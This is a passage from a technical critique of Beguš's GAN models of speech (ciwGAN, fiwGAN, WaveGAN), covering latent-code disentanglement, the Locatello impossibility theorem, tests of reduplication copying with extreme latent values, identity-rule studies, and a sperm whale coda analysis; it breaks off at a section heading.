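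The nasality results do not directly contradict the claim, because Chen and Elsner report changing only noise variables. Training rewards the generator for making the code recoverable, but not for reserving a noise variable for one feature. Chen and Elsner's results do count against the broader claim that single latent variables in GANs correspond to phonological features. Beguš himself had described the noise variables in *Generative Adversarial Phonology* as imperfect equivalents of phonetic features, with gradual rather than categorical effects.

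Differences in the data may explain more of the disagreement. At least seven noise variables governed the "s" in Beguš's first experiment with TIMIT, but one clearly stood out in the reduplication network. Beguš attributes this to the less varied recordings. Chen and Elsner used TIMIT for their English networks, so their data had more speakers and more varied syllables than the reduplication recordings.

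The most direct way to reconcile the findings would be to test the code in the nasality networks. These networks appear to have three code variables and 97 noise variables. If the code is one-hot, it has three classes, but the English data contain two types of syllable and the French data four. Researchers could train new networks with one class per syllable type, change the code and the noise variables within their training ranges, and count how often each changes nasality and how often it changes anything else. If the code could change nasality without changing anything else, and the noise variables could not, both sets of findings would hold.

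There is evidence that a code can hold information that single noise variables lack. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* takes the nine-word ciwGAN after 45,000 training steps and passes the first-layer weights of one latent variable at a time through the rest of the generator. The weights of each code variable produced a different one of the nine words. The nine noise variables with the largest weights produced no recognisable words. But the paper notes that noise weights never pass through the network alone during training, so these outputs only approximate what the noise contributes. A noise variable could still change the word in combination with a code.

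### Uneven codes in image generators

Results for image generators are less encouraging. *Disentangling by Factorising* tested an InfoGAN by passing an image of a handwritten digit through its encoder, keeping the recovered code fixed and varying only the noise. The digit often changed, so the noise carried some of the information that the ten-way categorical code was supposed to hold.

The number of classes in the categorical code affected which variables carried information about the digit. With only two classes, the code could not distinguish ten digits, and the continuous codes and noise variables carried much more of that information. With twenty classes, the code had more classes than it needed, yet the continuous codes still affected which digit appeared, while the noise variables carried less information about the digit than before. The wrong number of classes can thus spread a feature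 over several variables, and providing extra classes does not reliably prevent this.

*Disentangling by Factorising* also tested a version of InfoGAN with the Wasserstein objective and gradient penalty, the combination that ciwGAN uses. Training became stable, but the codes still mixed features. The researchers trained this version on simple pictures of three shapes, with a three-way categorical code for shape and four continuous codes for the other features. Even in the run with the best disentanglement score, the categorical code partly controlled the shape's position, and the continuous codes learned only its size. The researchers suggest that InfoGAN may be sensitive to network design, which they did not tune extensively, so other designs might do better.

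These results are relevant to Beguš's expectation that codes will stand for words. In recorded speech, a word's start time could play the same role as position in the pictures.

### An impossibility theorem

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Locatello and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem concerns two or more independent latent variables $z_1,\dots,z_d$ with a joint probability density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. It establishes that there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which

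- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and
- almost everywhere, every component of $f(z)$ changes when any single component of $z$ changes, or $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$.

The proof constructs $f$ in steps:

$$f(z)=g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(z)))\big)$$

The function $g$ makes each variable uniform between 0 and 1, and $h$ then makes each one standard normal. Both act on each variable separately. The matrix $A$ then rotates or reflects the space so that each new variable depends on all the old ones. This does not change the joint distribution, because the joint distribution of independent standard normal variables is the same in every direction. For example, $A$ could replace two such variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent and standard normal. The last two steps restore the original distributions.

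If each variable in a generator $G(z)$ controls one feature, we can define a second generator $\hat G(\hat z)=G(f^{-1}(\hat z))$ in which each variable can affect every feature. Both produce exactly the same distribution of outputs, so a method that receives only the outputs cannot distinguish the two generators. Yet a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, even unlimited data would not remove this ambiguity.

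The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. A network's design and training may favour one solution, and the structure of real data may make that solution the right one. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions. They also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into latent variables and reconstruct the data from them. They used six methods, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and the strength of its penalty term together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point.

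These networks had continuous latent variables and no discriminator evaluating whole images, so the percentages may not apply to GANs. The percentages are still a reason to distrust conclusions from a single trained network. Beguš trained one ciwGAN on the reduplication recordings, and only repeated training from new starting points could show how often the code becomes linked to doubling.

### What the theorem leaves open for discrete codes

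The theorem applies to the noise variables of a ciwGAN, which are continuous and independent. It does not literally cover the code, because a discrete variable has no density. Rotating a code made of 0s and 1s would also produce values that never occur in training. For a one-hot code with equally likely classes, rearranging the classes only changes their names.

Assignments of words to binary codes can differ in more than how the variables and their values are labeled. Three binary variables have eight settings, and there are 40,320 ways to assign eight words to them. Reordering the variables or exchanging 0 and 1 in any of them accounts for only 48 versions of each assignment, which leaves 840 that differ in which words share a value on which variable. If the eight words are equally common, all 840 can produce the same outputs and let the Q-network recover the code perfectly. Beguš's finding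 that the fiwGAN associates binary codes with different words therefore does not by itself show that the three variables act as meaningful features.

Even a two-way code can become mixed with the noise. The following example is a construction, not a result from the literature. Suppose half of all words are doubled and half have a high pitch, independently of each other. One generator uses the code for doubling and the sign of a noise variable for pitch. A second generator reverses the effect of the code whenever the noise variable is positive:

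| Code | Noise variable | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,0] | negative | plain, low | plain, low |
| [1,0] | positive | plain, high | doubled, high |
| [0,1] | negative | doubled, low | doubled, low |
| [0,1] | positive | doubled, high | plain, high |

Both generators produce the four kinds of word equally often, so the discriminator cannot tell the generators apart. The Q-network can recover the code perfectly from either one's output, and for the second it only has to combine doubling and pitch. The training objective therefore has the same value for both, even though the second generator's code has no average effect on doubling.

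The reduplication network clearly differs from the second generator, because all 45 changes in the interpolation test went from plain to doubled. A network may also learn the first arrangement more easily, since that arrangement doesn't require it to reverse the code's effect. Such a preference would be one of the assumptions Locatello and colleagues say a method needs.

### Assumptions that make discrete variables identifiable

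The structure of some models rules out these alternatives. In *Deep Discrete Encoders*, Lee and Gu (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, models with one or more layers of binary latent variables are identifiable, meaning that the data determine the variables uniquely, apart from their order. The main condition is that each latent variable has at least three "pure children", variables in the layer below that depend on it and on no other latent variable in its layer. The variables in each layer must also be independent of one another once the layer above is fixed, and researchers must know how many latent variables there are.

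For instance, a latent variable in a collection of documents might represent the topic of space travel, and three words might depend on that topic alone. The pattern in which these words occur links the variable to the topic. Lee and Gu also prove a weaker result, in which each latent variable still needs three children, but these may also depend on other latent variables. Uniqueness then holds for almost all parameter values rather than all.

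A ciwGAN lacks this structure. Its first layer mixes all 100 latent variables, so every point of the sound wave can depend on every code variable. Neighbouring points also remain related when the code is fixed, because the same noise variables affect them. Lee and Gu's result therefore does not guarantee anything about the reduplication code, though it indicates what a generator would need before researchers could expect the same code from every successful training run.

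## Testing combinations absent from the training data

A code may control doubling even if the network has not learned to copy. The generator could have stored a separate doubled form for each first consonant in its training data, and the code could just choose between plain forms and stored doubled ones. Words beginning with "s" help distinguish copying from storage because the training recordings contain them only in plain form. A generator that relies on stored forms has no doubled form for "sala", but one that copies should be able to produce "sasala".

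Beguš calls this wug-testing, after a classic experiment in which children had to form the plural of the invented word "wug". An experimenter can give a child a new word and ask for another form of it. The generator does not take words as input, so Beguš looked for a latent variable that makes words begin with "s", and then set this variable and the doubling code at the same time.

### Finding a variable for "s"

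He drew 500 noise vectors, generated an output from each at both code settings, and noted which of the 1,000 outputs contained an "s". He then used Lasso logistic regression to predict the "s" from the 98 noise variables. Lasso chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\ell(\beta)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{98}|\beta_j|$$

where $\ell(\beta)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the labels of the $N$ outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks all the weights and sets the weakest to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of relevant variables. To choose $\lambda$, he repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the outputs and checked its predictions on the remaining tenth.

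The noise variable $z_{90}$ had the largest weight. Beguš described it as the variable that encodes "s" in the first draft of the paper, but as one of the variables that encode it in the published version. The weaker wording is safer because Lasso can exaggerate how much one variable stands out. In the simplest case, a linear regression with uncorrelated variables, it reduces every weight by the same amount. If that amount is 0.3, weights of 1.0 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.1, so the first variable looks seven times as important as the second instead of two and a half times. The order stays the same, so $z_{90}$ was still a sensible choice.

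### Forcing "s" and doubling together

With the code at [0,3] and $z_{90}$ at 4, one output was "sesiji", where "e" is the short, indistinct vowel of the copied syllable. At [0,7.25] and $z_{90}=7$, about 33 of 100 outputs were doubled words with an "s" in both the copied syllable and the original, such as "sesiru". The first draft gives 40 at one point, but this is evidently an error, because it also mentions "the other 67" outputs and later uses 33.

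The other 67 outputs were either doubled words with a different first consonant or plain words with "s". Beguš found none in which the two consonants clearly differed, as they would in "pesiji" or "sepila". The absence of such mismatches is better evidence of copying than the success rate, because recombining memorised syllables would give "pesiji" and never "sesiji", whereas the generator produced "sesiji" and not "pesiji". If none of 33 doubled words with "s" had a mismatch, the true share of mismatches is probably below 9 per cent.

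That calculation treats the 33 outputs as separate pieces of evidence, which may overstate the strength of the result. Extreme values make a generator's outputs more alike, so many of the 33 could be nearly the same word. All of them had the vowel "i" after the second "s". The training data contain nine plain words that begin with "si", and counting how many of the nine appeared in doubled form would show how far the pattern extends. To obtain another vowel, Beguš repeated the regression to predict "sa", which led him to $z_4$. The generator produced "sesaru" with $z_4$ at 9.5 and the code at [0,7.5]. He gives no count for this pair of values.

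The test also provides little evidence about vowels, and clearly supports only the copying of the consonant. The copied vowel is so short that Beguš had trouble identifying it in the outputs and transcribed it as the same indistinct vowel by default.

Before the experiment, the speaker of the training words also read "sesiji" and "sesaru" aloud. She had not heard any generated words, and these recordings were not part of the training data. Beguš compared their spectrograms with those of the outputs and found clear parallels, though he reports no measurements. The comparison makes it less likely that he mistook an unrelated noise for a second "s".

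His counts suggest that the two features appeared together less often than they would by chance. All 100 outputs had at least one feature and 33 had both, so the number of doubled words and the number of words with "s" add up to 133. If 80 outputs were doubled and 53 had an "s", for example, independent features would give about 42 outputs with both and about 9 with neither. Other splits also give more than 33 with both, unless one feature appears in all 100 outputs. A generator that had partly learned to leave "s" words undoubled, as they are in the recordings, would produce this pattern.

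It is also unclear how typical the 33 per cent is, because Beguš does not explain why he chose the values 7.25 and 7. If he tried several pairs and reported the one that gave the most doubled "s" words, another pair would probably give fewer.

### The same test without a Q-network

Beguš repeated the experiment with WaveGAN, which has no Q-network or categorical code. He trained it on the same recordings for almost the same number of rounds. Because all 100 latent variables were noise variables, he had to search for those linked to doubling as well as those linked to "s". He labelled 500 outputs for both features and again used Lasso. Two variables, $z_{91}$ and $z_5$, stood out for doubling, and $z_{17}$ for "s".

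With $z_{91}$ and $z_{17}$ both at -8.5, 1 of 100 outputs was a doubled word with "s" in both places. With $z_5$ at -9.25 and $z_{17}$ at -9, there were 4, including "sesiri". These outputs suggest that a generator can double "s" words without a Q-network, but the rates are far below 33 per cent, and random variation between noise vectors cannot explain the difference.

Beguš credits two features of ciwGAN for its better result: the requirement to produce output from which the code can be recovered, and the discrete code itself. His experiment removed both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Two more networks would complete the comparison:

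| | With a discrete code | With continuous variables only |
|---|---|---|
| With a Q-network | ciwGAN: 33 of 100 | not tested |
| Without a Q-network | not tested | WaveGAN: 1 and 4 of 100 |

The first missing network would have a Q-network that recovers a continuous variable. The second would receive a one-hot code that no network has to recover. There is some reason to expect little from the second design, because changing the code in an ordinary GAN had no clear meaning in the handwritten-digit experiments that introduced these codes.

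The comparison also does not separate control from copying. A generator may rarely produce "sesiji" because it does not copy, or because the chosen variables do not reliably produce "s" and doubling together. Counting how many of the doubled words containing an "s" have it in both places would separate these explanations. In ciwGAN, all of the about 33 such words do. Beguš does not report how many WaveGAN outputs had an "s" in only one place. If there were none, WaveGAN would match consonants as consistently as ciwGAN, and the Q-network would have improved only the researcher's ability to elicit such words.

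Beguš also trained only one network of each kind. His significance tests compare outputs from these two networks, so they cannot show that ciwGAN would usually do better.

### Other ways to produce two "s" sounds

Copying here means that a single choice determines the consonant in both places. A generator could also produce "sesiji" without copying, in at least three ways. These explanations and the tests for them are inferences from the generator's design and from published counts, and Beguš's paper does not propose them.

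$z_{90}$ might add a hiss to every consonant of the kind that begins words in the training data, such as "p", "d" or "m", and leave "l", "r" and "j" alone, because these occur only at the start of the last syllable. The generator would then start from a familiar doubled word such as "pepiji" and turn each "p" into an "s" separately. Adding a hiss only at the start of the word would produce words such as "sepila", which he did not find, and adding one at the start of every syllable would produce "sesisi" instead of "sesiji".

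Raising $z_{90}$ slowly while keeping the code and the other noise variables fixed could show whether the variable acts on each consonant separately or selects the word's first consonant. If "pepiji" became "pesiji" or "sepiji" on its way to "sesiji", the variable would be acting on each consonant separately. If both consonants changed at the same value, either explanation would still be possible. A stronger test requires new training data that include undoubled three-syllable words such as "batala". A variable that adds a hiss to every such consonant would turn "batala" into "sasala", whereas one that selects the word's first consonant would turn it into "satala".

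The generator could also blend patterns it has learned separately. Beguš's five-word network did this when it produced "watery", a word absent from its training data that combines "water" with the last vowel of "oily". When he trained the network further and used the same latent variables, some of the "watery" outputs became "water" and others "oily".

A simple blend does not easily explain "sesiji", however. In the plain word "siji", the hiss comes at the beginning. If words begin at about the same point in every recording, laying "siji" over a doubled word such as "tetaji" would put a hiss in the first consonant's place and leave a "t" in the second. The doubled words cannot supply much of the missing noise either, because Beguš excluded those with the most "s"-like consonants. More complicated blends remain possible, and researchers could test for them by withholding the doubled forms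 of each consonant in turn. If the generator blends, it should do well with "m", which resembles the "n" in the doubled training words, and badly with consonants that have no close neighbour. If it copies, its success should depend on how well it can produce the consonant in plain words.

The third explanation is that two extreme values add up to a doubled "s" word even though training never established a connection between them. As *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* explains, the first layer adds up one grid of weights per latent variable, each multiplied by the variable's value. In the "s" test, the sum before any further processing was

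$$7.25\,W_c+7\,W_{90}+\sum_{j\neq 90}z_jW_j+b$$

where $W_c$ is the grid of the code variable for doubling, $W_{90}$ is the grid of $z_{90}$, and $b$ contains the constants. If all weights were of similar size with random signs, the first two terms together would be nearly twice as large as the combined contribution of the other 97 noise variables. With both variables at 1, they would be only about a quarter as large. The later layers therefore received values unlike any they had processed in training.

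The easiest way to test this explanation is to look for doubled "s" words within the training range. Beguš generated 500 outputs at [0,1] when he searched for $z_{90}$. If 60 per cent of these were doubled, as in his earlier count, "s" was as common as in the recordings, and the two features were independent, about 40 would be doubled "s" words. Even a few would show that the combination does not depend on extreme values. If there were none in several thousand outputs, the 33 would be better evidence of how the network responds to large inputs than of what it does in normal use.

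A further check would be to run the rest of the generator on $W_{90}$ alone. If this produced a hiss in one place and adding $W_c$ produced a hiss in two, the second hiss would have to come from the code's own grid or from how later layers process the sum. If $W_{90}$ alone already produced a hiss in both places, no copying would be necessary.

### "Start" from a network that never heard "st"

Beguš's eight-word fiwGAN also produced a combination of sounds that was absent from its training data. He illustrates outputs for the code [2,2,2], which belongs to "dark", and transcribed two of them as "start" and two as "sart". None of the eight words contains the sequence "st". The spectrograms show the hiss of an "s", then a silence and the release of a "t", much as in recordings of real words with "st".

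Beguš interprets "start" as "dark" with an added "s", and argues that the first code variable may represent this sound. The codes for "ask", "greasy" and "suit" are [2,2,0], [2,0,0] and [2,0,2], so the first variable is on for all three words with an "s". It is also on for "dark". He examined 100 recordings of that word and found that about 27 ended in an "s"-like hiss after the "k", probably because the speakers often said "suit" next.

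He estimates the probability of a coincidence at 6/70, or 8.6 per cent. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight codes for the four words. The codes have three variables with two values each, so in six of the 70 choices all four words share a value on one variable.

This figure depends on counting "dark" as an "s" word, which Beguš did after seeing its code. The three words that clearly contain an "s" have 56 possible sets of codes. Each of the six groups of four codes contains four sets of three, so 24 of the 56 sets share a value, or 43 per cent. The probability that "dark" has the remaining code in such a group is one in five, which lowers the figure to 8.6 per cent. But the case for counting "year" is almost as good, because three of its recordings begin with a "sh"-like sound. If either word would have counted as support, the probability of a coincidence is about 17 per cent. Beguš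 says that the distribution could be due to chance.

The counts of outputs with an "s"-like sound do not settle the matter either. All but the first of these codes have the first variable off:

| Code | Associated word | Outputs with an "s", "z" or "f" |
|---|---|---|
| [2,2,2] | dark | 35 |
| [0,0,0] | none clear | 43 |
| [0,0,2] | carry | 41 |
| [0,2,0] | water | 1 |
| [0,2,2] | year or like | 0 |

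Two codes with the first variable off produced more of these sounds than the code for "dark". Beguš attributes one of the high counts to the unusual recordings of "year", but in his list the code for "year" has a count of zero, and the count of 41 belongs to the code for "carry". He also fitted a regression to all 800 outputs, in which the first variable had the strongest effect on whether an output contained an "s". That result is hard to interpret because three of the four words for which the variable is on contain an "s".

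He relies more on the fact that the "s" outputs for "dark" include new words, while most of those with the first variable off are words from the training data. A blend could explain the new words too. The code for "suit" differs from that for "dark" in one variable, and a "t" after "s" lacks its usual puff of air and sounds much like a "d". Putting the "s" and "t" of "suit" around the "dar" of "dark" would therefore give something very close to "start".

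Results at larger code values are also evidence against a separate "s" variable. When Beguš raised all three variables to 5, only seven of the 100 outputs resembled "sark" instead of "dark", and at 15 none did. If the first variable represented "s" in every word, these values should have produced more "s" sounds, although the other two variables rose as well. Training the network several times would give a clearer answer, because the three "s" words should share a value by chance in about 43 per cent of networks that give each word its own code.

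Even if the first variable does represent "s", producing "start" only requires the generator to add one sound to others. No part of the word has to match another, so "start" is not evidence of an identity rule.

### Networks that join words

Beguš and colleagues later withheld a combination of whole words from training. They trained a modified fiwGAN on single recordings of "greasy", "suit" and "water", alone and in pairs, with varying amounts of silence around them. The 700 training examples included "greasy water" and "water suit" but never "greasy" and "suit" together, in either order. With the code at [15,0,0], 17 of 20 outputs were "greasy suit".

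This rate is higher than in the "s" test, but the task was easier. The training data had "greasy" as a first word and "suit" as a second word, so the generator only needed to combine them in the positions they had in training. The value 15 is also far outside the training range, and in a search over many codes, the withheld pair appeared most often when at least one variable was negative.

A second result from the same study supports the explanation based on two extreme values. In a ciwGAN trained only on single words, setting one code variable to -1.5 produced an indistinct "greasy" in about half of the outputs. When the researchers made this variable more negative and set another to a positive value, they obtained "year greasy", "suit greasy", "ask greasy" and "water greasy", each in nine or ten out of ten outputs. The word with the positive value came first. Two large values can therefore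 produce an orderly combination that no training example contains, so an orderly "sesiji" is not in itself a sign of copying.

The networks also repeated words, although no training example contained a repetition. One of them, trained on five single words, produced "greasy greasy" in seven of ten outputs at one code setting. In a larger sample with many different codes, 2,753 of 31,250 outputs (8.8 per cent) contained a repeated word. Beguš and colleagues conclude that the network had systematically learned to repeat, but they do not compare this rate with chance. If a generator picked two words independently from the five, one pair in five would be a repetition, so chance could produce the 8.8 per cent if 44 per cent of the outputs had two words. An automatic transcriber labelled the outputs, and in a test on another network it agreed with human listeners on only about 54 per cent of words.

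Researchers could control for spontaneous repetition in the "s" test by training a ciwGAN on the plain words alone and setting its variables to equally extreme values. If this network sometimes produced "sasala" or "papala", the original network's doubled "s" words might come partly from a general tendency of such generators to repeat sounds, rather than from the doubled words in its training data.

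*A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Šegedin, 2025) describes a more general limitation of such tests. Changing latent variables mostly produces variations on the training words, because the first layer ties sounds to positions within those words. Šegedin trained some ciwGANs on six words in which "s" never comes directly before a vowel, such as "scope" and "whisky", and others on a set that included "sap" and "bossy". He then bypassed the first layer and fed random values into the layers after it. This produced recognisable speech sounds only when he had reduced the first layer's output from 1,024 values per time step to 8 before training.

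In those smaller networks, the delay between an "s" and the next vowel was longer when the training words had kept the two apart. He found no significant difference between normal outputs and those from random values. The later layers had apparently learned a restriction on neighbouring sounds that did not depend on particular words. Reduplication relates sounds in different syllables, so this result does not show that the later layers could copy. The same technique could test whether they can, by checking whether random values also produce words with matching consonants.

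### Identity rules in other networks

Studies of other networks have continued the dispute over whether neural networks can learn identity rules. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes networks that learned through ordinary training to judge whether items are the same, including items they had not seen before. They succeeded when the input represented each item as a pattern across many numbers instead of giving it a unit of its own. This may be relevant to speech because a new consonant in a recording shares many acoustic properties with familiar ones. However, those networks receive the items they compare, whereas Beguš's generator has to produce both syllables itself.

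*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports a failure that the "s" test could not have detected. The researchers tested a network that learns new rules from examples and had been trained on rules with outputs of two to eight words. It could learn to repeat a word two to eight times, but not nine. It also could not learn to produce the word just once, so limited memory cannot explain the failure. When the researchers left rules with four-word outputs out of the training, the network became unreliable at that length too. A network can therefore repeat words correctly at every length it was trained on without having learned a general rule for repetition.

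In the "s" test, only the consonant was new. The generator always had to add one copy of a consonant and a vowel. Training networks on other patterns could show whether the ability extends to longer copies or to multiple copies.

More varied training data may also prevent a network from learning the wrong procedure. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained networks on short sequences and tested them on sequences of up to 500 symbols. On binary addition, some networks gave correct answers at the training lengths but scored only 72 to 83 per cent on longer inputs, because they had learned a procedure that matched addition only on the training examples. On sequence duplication, networks trained on inputs of up to ten symbols learned the correct procedure in every run. Those tests used new lengths but not new symbols, so they do not answer the question about "s". An equivalent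 test for reduplication would train several networks with different numbers of doubled consonants and measure how many consonants a network needs before it doubles the withheld ones within its training range.

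## Applying the method where the right answer is unknown: sperm whale calls

No one can check a code for sperm whale calls the way linguists can check a code for English words, by comparing it with the words. Sperm whales exchange codas, short series of clicks that they learn from one another. Biologists classify codas by the number and timing of the clicks. They know that codas help identify a whale's clan, but not what an individual coda means. Beguš and colleagues trained a fiwGAN on codas and used its code to look for properties that might matter to the whales. They call their method "causal disentanglement with extreme values".

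### Recordings, network and measurements

The recordings come from tags attached to whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica between 2014 and 2018. The clan there uses about 22 types of coda. Beguš and colleagues kept the five most common types and excluded recordings in which other whales were too loud, leaving 2,209 codas. Four of the types have five clicks and the other has four. In the type called 1+1+3, two widely spaced clicks come before three quick ones, while the clicks in 5R1 are evenly spaced.

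The network had 95 noise variables and five binary code variables. The paper calls the code variables bits and numbers them from 0 to 4. After training, the researchers drew 2,500 noise vectors. For each vector, they moved each bit in turn from -1 to 12.5 while keeping the other four at 0.

A program measured the outputs. Its click detector keeps only frequencies between 2 and 16 kHz, ignores peaks below 40 per cent of the loudest one, and requires at least 40 milliseconds between clicks. If several sets of peaks meet these conditions, it selects the most evenly spaced set. The outputs became noisier as the values of the bits increased, and the researchers stopped at 12.5 to keep the measurements consistent. At values below -1, the generator produced noise too often for the researchers to measure anything.

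### Dose-response curves

Drug researchers often test several doses and plot the average outcome against the dose. Beguš and colleagues treat the value of a bit as the dose. Let $Y_i(t)$ be an outcome, such as the number of clicks, for noise vector $i$ when the bit has the value $t$. The average treatment effect then becomes a curve:

$$\hat{\tau}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(t)-Y_i(t')\big]$$

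Here $N$ is 2,500 and $t'$ is the baseline dose. The baseline in a drug trial is usually no drug, but a bit has no obvious baseline, so the researchers drew curves from two, -1 and 1.

They also used a measure that needs no baseline, the incremental causal effect. It is the change in the average outcome when the dose rises by a very small amount $\delta$:

$$\tau_{\text{ICE}}=\mathbb{E}[Y(T+\delta)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(T)]$$

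In practice, they calculated the slope between neighbouring tested values and averaged it over all noise vectors and all $N_t$ tested values:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{k=1}^{N_t}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta Y_i(t_k)}{\Delta t_k}$$

For the number of clicks, the results per unit of the bit were:

| Values averaged | Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
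| -1 to 12.5 | -0.028 | 0.096 | -0.039 | -0.007 | -0.046 |
| 1 to 12.5 | -0.082 | 0.079 | -0.087 | -0.038 | -0.083 |

Only bit 1 increased the number of clicks. The average slope does not fully remove the baseline. If the tested values are evenly spaced, the changes between neighbouring values add up to the change from the lowest value to the highest, so $\hat{\theta}$ is roughly that total change divided by 13.5 and the lowest value acts as the baseline. For bit 1, the total change is about 1.3 clicks.

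### What each bit changed

As the bits were raised to higher values, bit 1 kept affecting the number of clicks, while the effects of the other bits levelled off. Raising bit 1 also made the intervals between clicks shorter and more equal, for every number of clicks from 2 to 11. Some outputs resembled a real coda type with nine evenly spaced clicks, although the training data contained only codas with four or five clicks. Long codas in real whales also tend to be faster and more regular, and Beguš and colleagues conclude that the network had inferred a property of codas that were absent from its training data.

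Bit 0 affected the frequency of the clicks. For values above 1, each unit of bit 0 raised the clicks' mean frequency by an average of 129 Hz, while the other bits changed it by between -15 and 11 Hz. Bit 3 affected how much the frequency varied from click to click within a coda. Each unit of bit 3 raised the standard deviation by 21 Hz, while the other bits lowered it by 10 to 31 Hz. The researchers did not match bits 2 and 4 to any property.

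Beguš and colleagues then trained a second network with six bits. One bit again had the largest effect on the number of clicks, this time bit 0, with a smaller effect from bit 4. It doesn't matter that the bit changed, because the order of the variables is arbitrary. This result makes it less likely that the link between one bit and the number of clicks was an accident of training. They show the second network's results only for the number of clicks, so the two acoustic findings come from the first network alone.

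### Inside and outside the training range

The paper acknowledges that the bits' effects are highly entangled between -1 and 1 and separate only at higher values.

The published slopes give a rough estimate of the change on each side of 1. The following totals are not in the paper. They come from multiplying each slope by the width of its range, then subtracting the total above 1 from the whole to get the total below it. This assumes evenly spaced test values.

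| Bit | Clicks, -1 to 1 | Clicks, 1 to 12.5 | Mean frequency, -1 to 1 | Mean frequency, 1 to 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.57 | -0.94 | -640 Hz | +1,480 Hz |
| 1 | +0.39 | +0.91 | -530 Hz | +130 Hz |
| 2 | +0.47 | -1.00 | -650 Hz | +50 Hz |
| 3 | +0.34 | -0.44 | -510 Hz | -100 Hz |
| 4 | +0.33 | -0.95 | -550 Hz | -170 Hz |

Between -1 and 1, all five bits added clicks, and bit 1 had only the third-largest effect. All five also lowered the mean frequency, including bit 0, which raised it strongly at higher values. The exact figures depend on the spacing of the tested values, but the directions would be the same if at least three-fifths of those values were above 1. Beguš and colleagues note that bit 0's effect on frequency begins to separate from that of the other bits only at a value of about 5.

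An effect at extreme values is evidence about normal operation only if the same effect occurs at the training values. Bit 1 may meet this condition, though nothing here shows that it differed from the other bits within the training range. The published figures suggest that bit 0 does not meet it.

The training range is itself doubtful, another problem the paper does not discuss. The paper gives the range as -1 to 1, but also says that the bits were Bernoulli variables in training, which are either 0 or 1. A bit set to -1 is therefore outside its training range, and the paper shows that the output there can be noise. A change from noise to recognisable clicks could explain why all five bits have such similar effects between -1 and 1.

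Comparing 0 with 1 would avoid this problem. Setting any of the five bits to 0 gives the same code, [0,0,0,0,0], so their curves must meet there, and any difference at 1 is due to the bit the researchers raised. Beguš and colleagues published both trained networks, so others could run this comparison. It would still cover only six of the 32 code settings used in training, because the researchers never switched on two bits together.

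Results from setting a bit above 1 are hard to interpret because large inputs to such a generator can make its outputs more uniform whether or not training gave the input a meaning. In addition, one of the five bits has to have the largest effect on any property that researchers measure. A good control would be to raise each of the 95 noise variables to 12.5 and count how many change the frequency as strongly as bit 0 does.

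The paper's best evidence against this objection is that not every bit behaves this way. For bits 2 and 4, the average spectrum of the output, which describes how its energy is distributed over frequencies, stabilised once the bit's value was near 1. For the other three bits, it continued to change. Large values therefore do not strongly affect every property. But raising bit 2 or bit 4 from 1 to 12.5 still removed about one click, roughly as many as bit 1 added.

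The researchers also checked their results by predicting the outcome from all 100 inputs with boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. They used SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, to see which ones mattered. For the number of clicks, most of the credit went to bit 1. For regularity, more complex models found increasingly spurious relationships when bit 2 varied, but not when bit 1 did.

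This makes it unlikely that the noise variables account for the effect of bit 1. It cannot show that bit 1 matters more than the other bits, because each analysis used outputs in which only one bit varied and the others stayed at 0. The trees also learned from the same extreme values and click detector, so they would reproduce any error these introduced.

### Doubts about the regularity finding

The click detector prefers evenly spaced clicks, which the paper describes as a way to handle noisy output. The paper does not discuss how this preference could affect the finding about regularity. As a bit's value rises, the output becomes noisier, and the detector more often has to choose between several possible sets of clicks. Choosing the most even set would make the codas seem more regular, which is what the researchers found for bit 1.

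The detector's preference cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector treated all bits alike. Among codas with five clicks, the standard deviation of the intervals fell by 0.006 per unit of bit 1, but rose by 0.012 per unit of bit 2 or bit 4 and by 0.023 per unit of bit 0, so those three bits made the codas less regular. To measure the bias, researchers could run the detector on artificial codas with known click times and increasing noise. They could also switch off the preference and repeat the analysis.

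The same figures weaken the claim that bit 1 in particular controls regularity. Bit 0 made codas less regular for every number of clicks from 3 to 10, and its effect was larger than bit 1's from 4 clicks upwards. The paper's summary score counts only whether an effect is positive or negative, so it favours small effects with a consistent sign.

The standard deviation also depends on tempo. Halving every interval in a coda halves the standard deviation without changing the rhythm. Since bit 1 shortens the intervals, it would lower the standard deviation even if it didn't make the rhythm more regular. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean interval would correct for tempo.

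The researchers analysed codas with different numbers of clicks separately, because regularity depends partly on the length of the coda. This is a sensible precaution when nothing in the experiment changes the number of clicks, but bit 1 does change it. Raising the bit therefore changes which noise vectors are in each group. An invented example with three vectors shows what can happen:

| Noise vector | Standard deviation of intervals | Clicks at low value | Clicks at high value |
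|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 ms | 4 | 4 |
| B | 60 ms | 4 | 5 |
| C | 80 ms | 5 | 5 |

At the low value, the average standard deviation is 40 ms for codas with four clicks and 80 ms for codas with five. At the high value, the averages are 20 and 70 ms. No vector's standard deviation changed. Both groups look more regular only because vector B moved from the four-click group to the five-click group. Because Beguš and colleagues ran every noise vector at every value, they could limit each comparison to vectors whose number of clicks stayed the same. They do not report whether they did.

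### From the network to the whales

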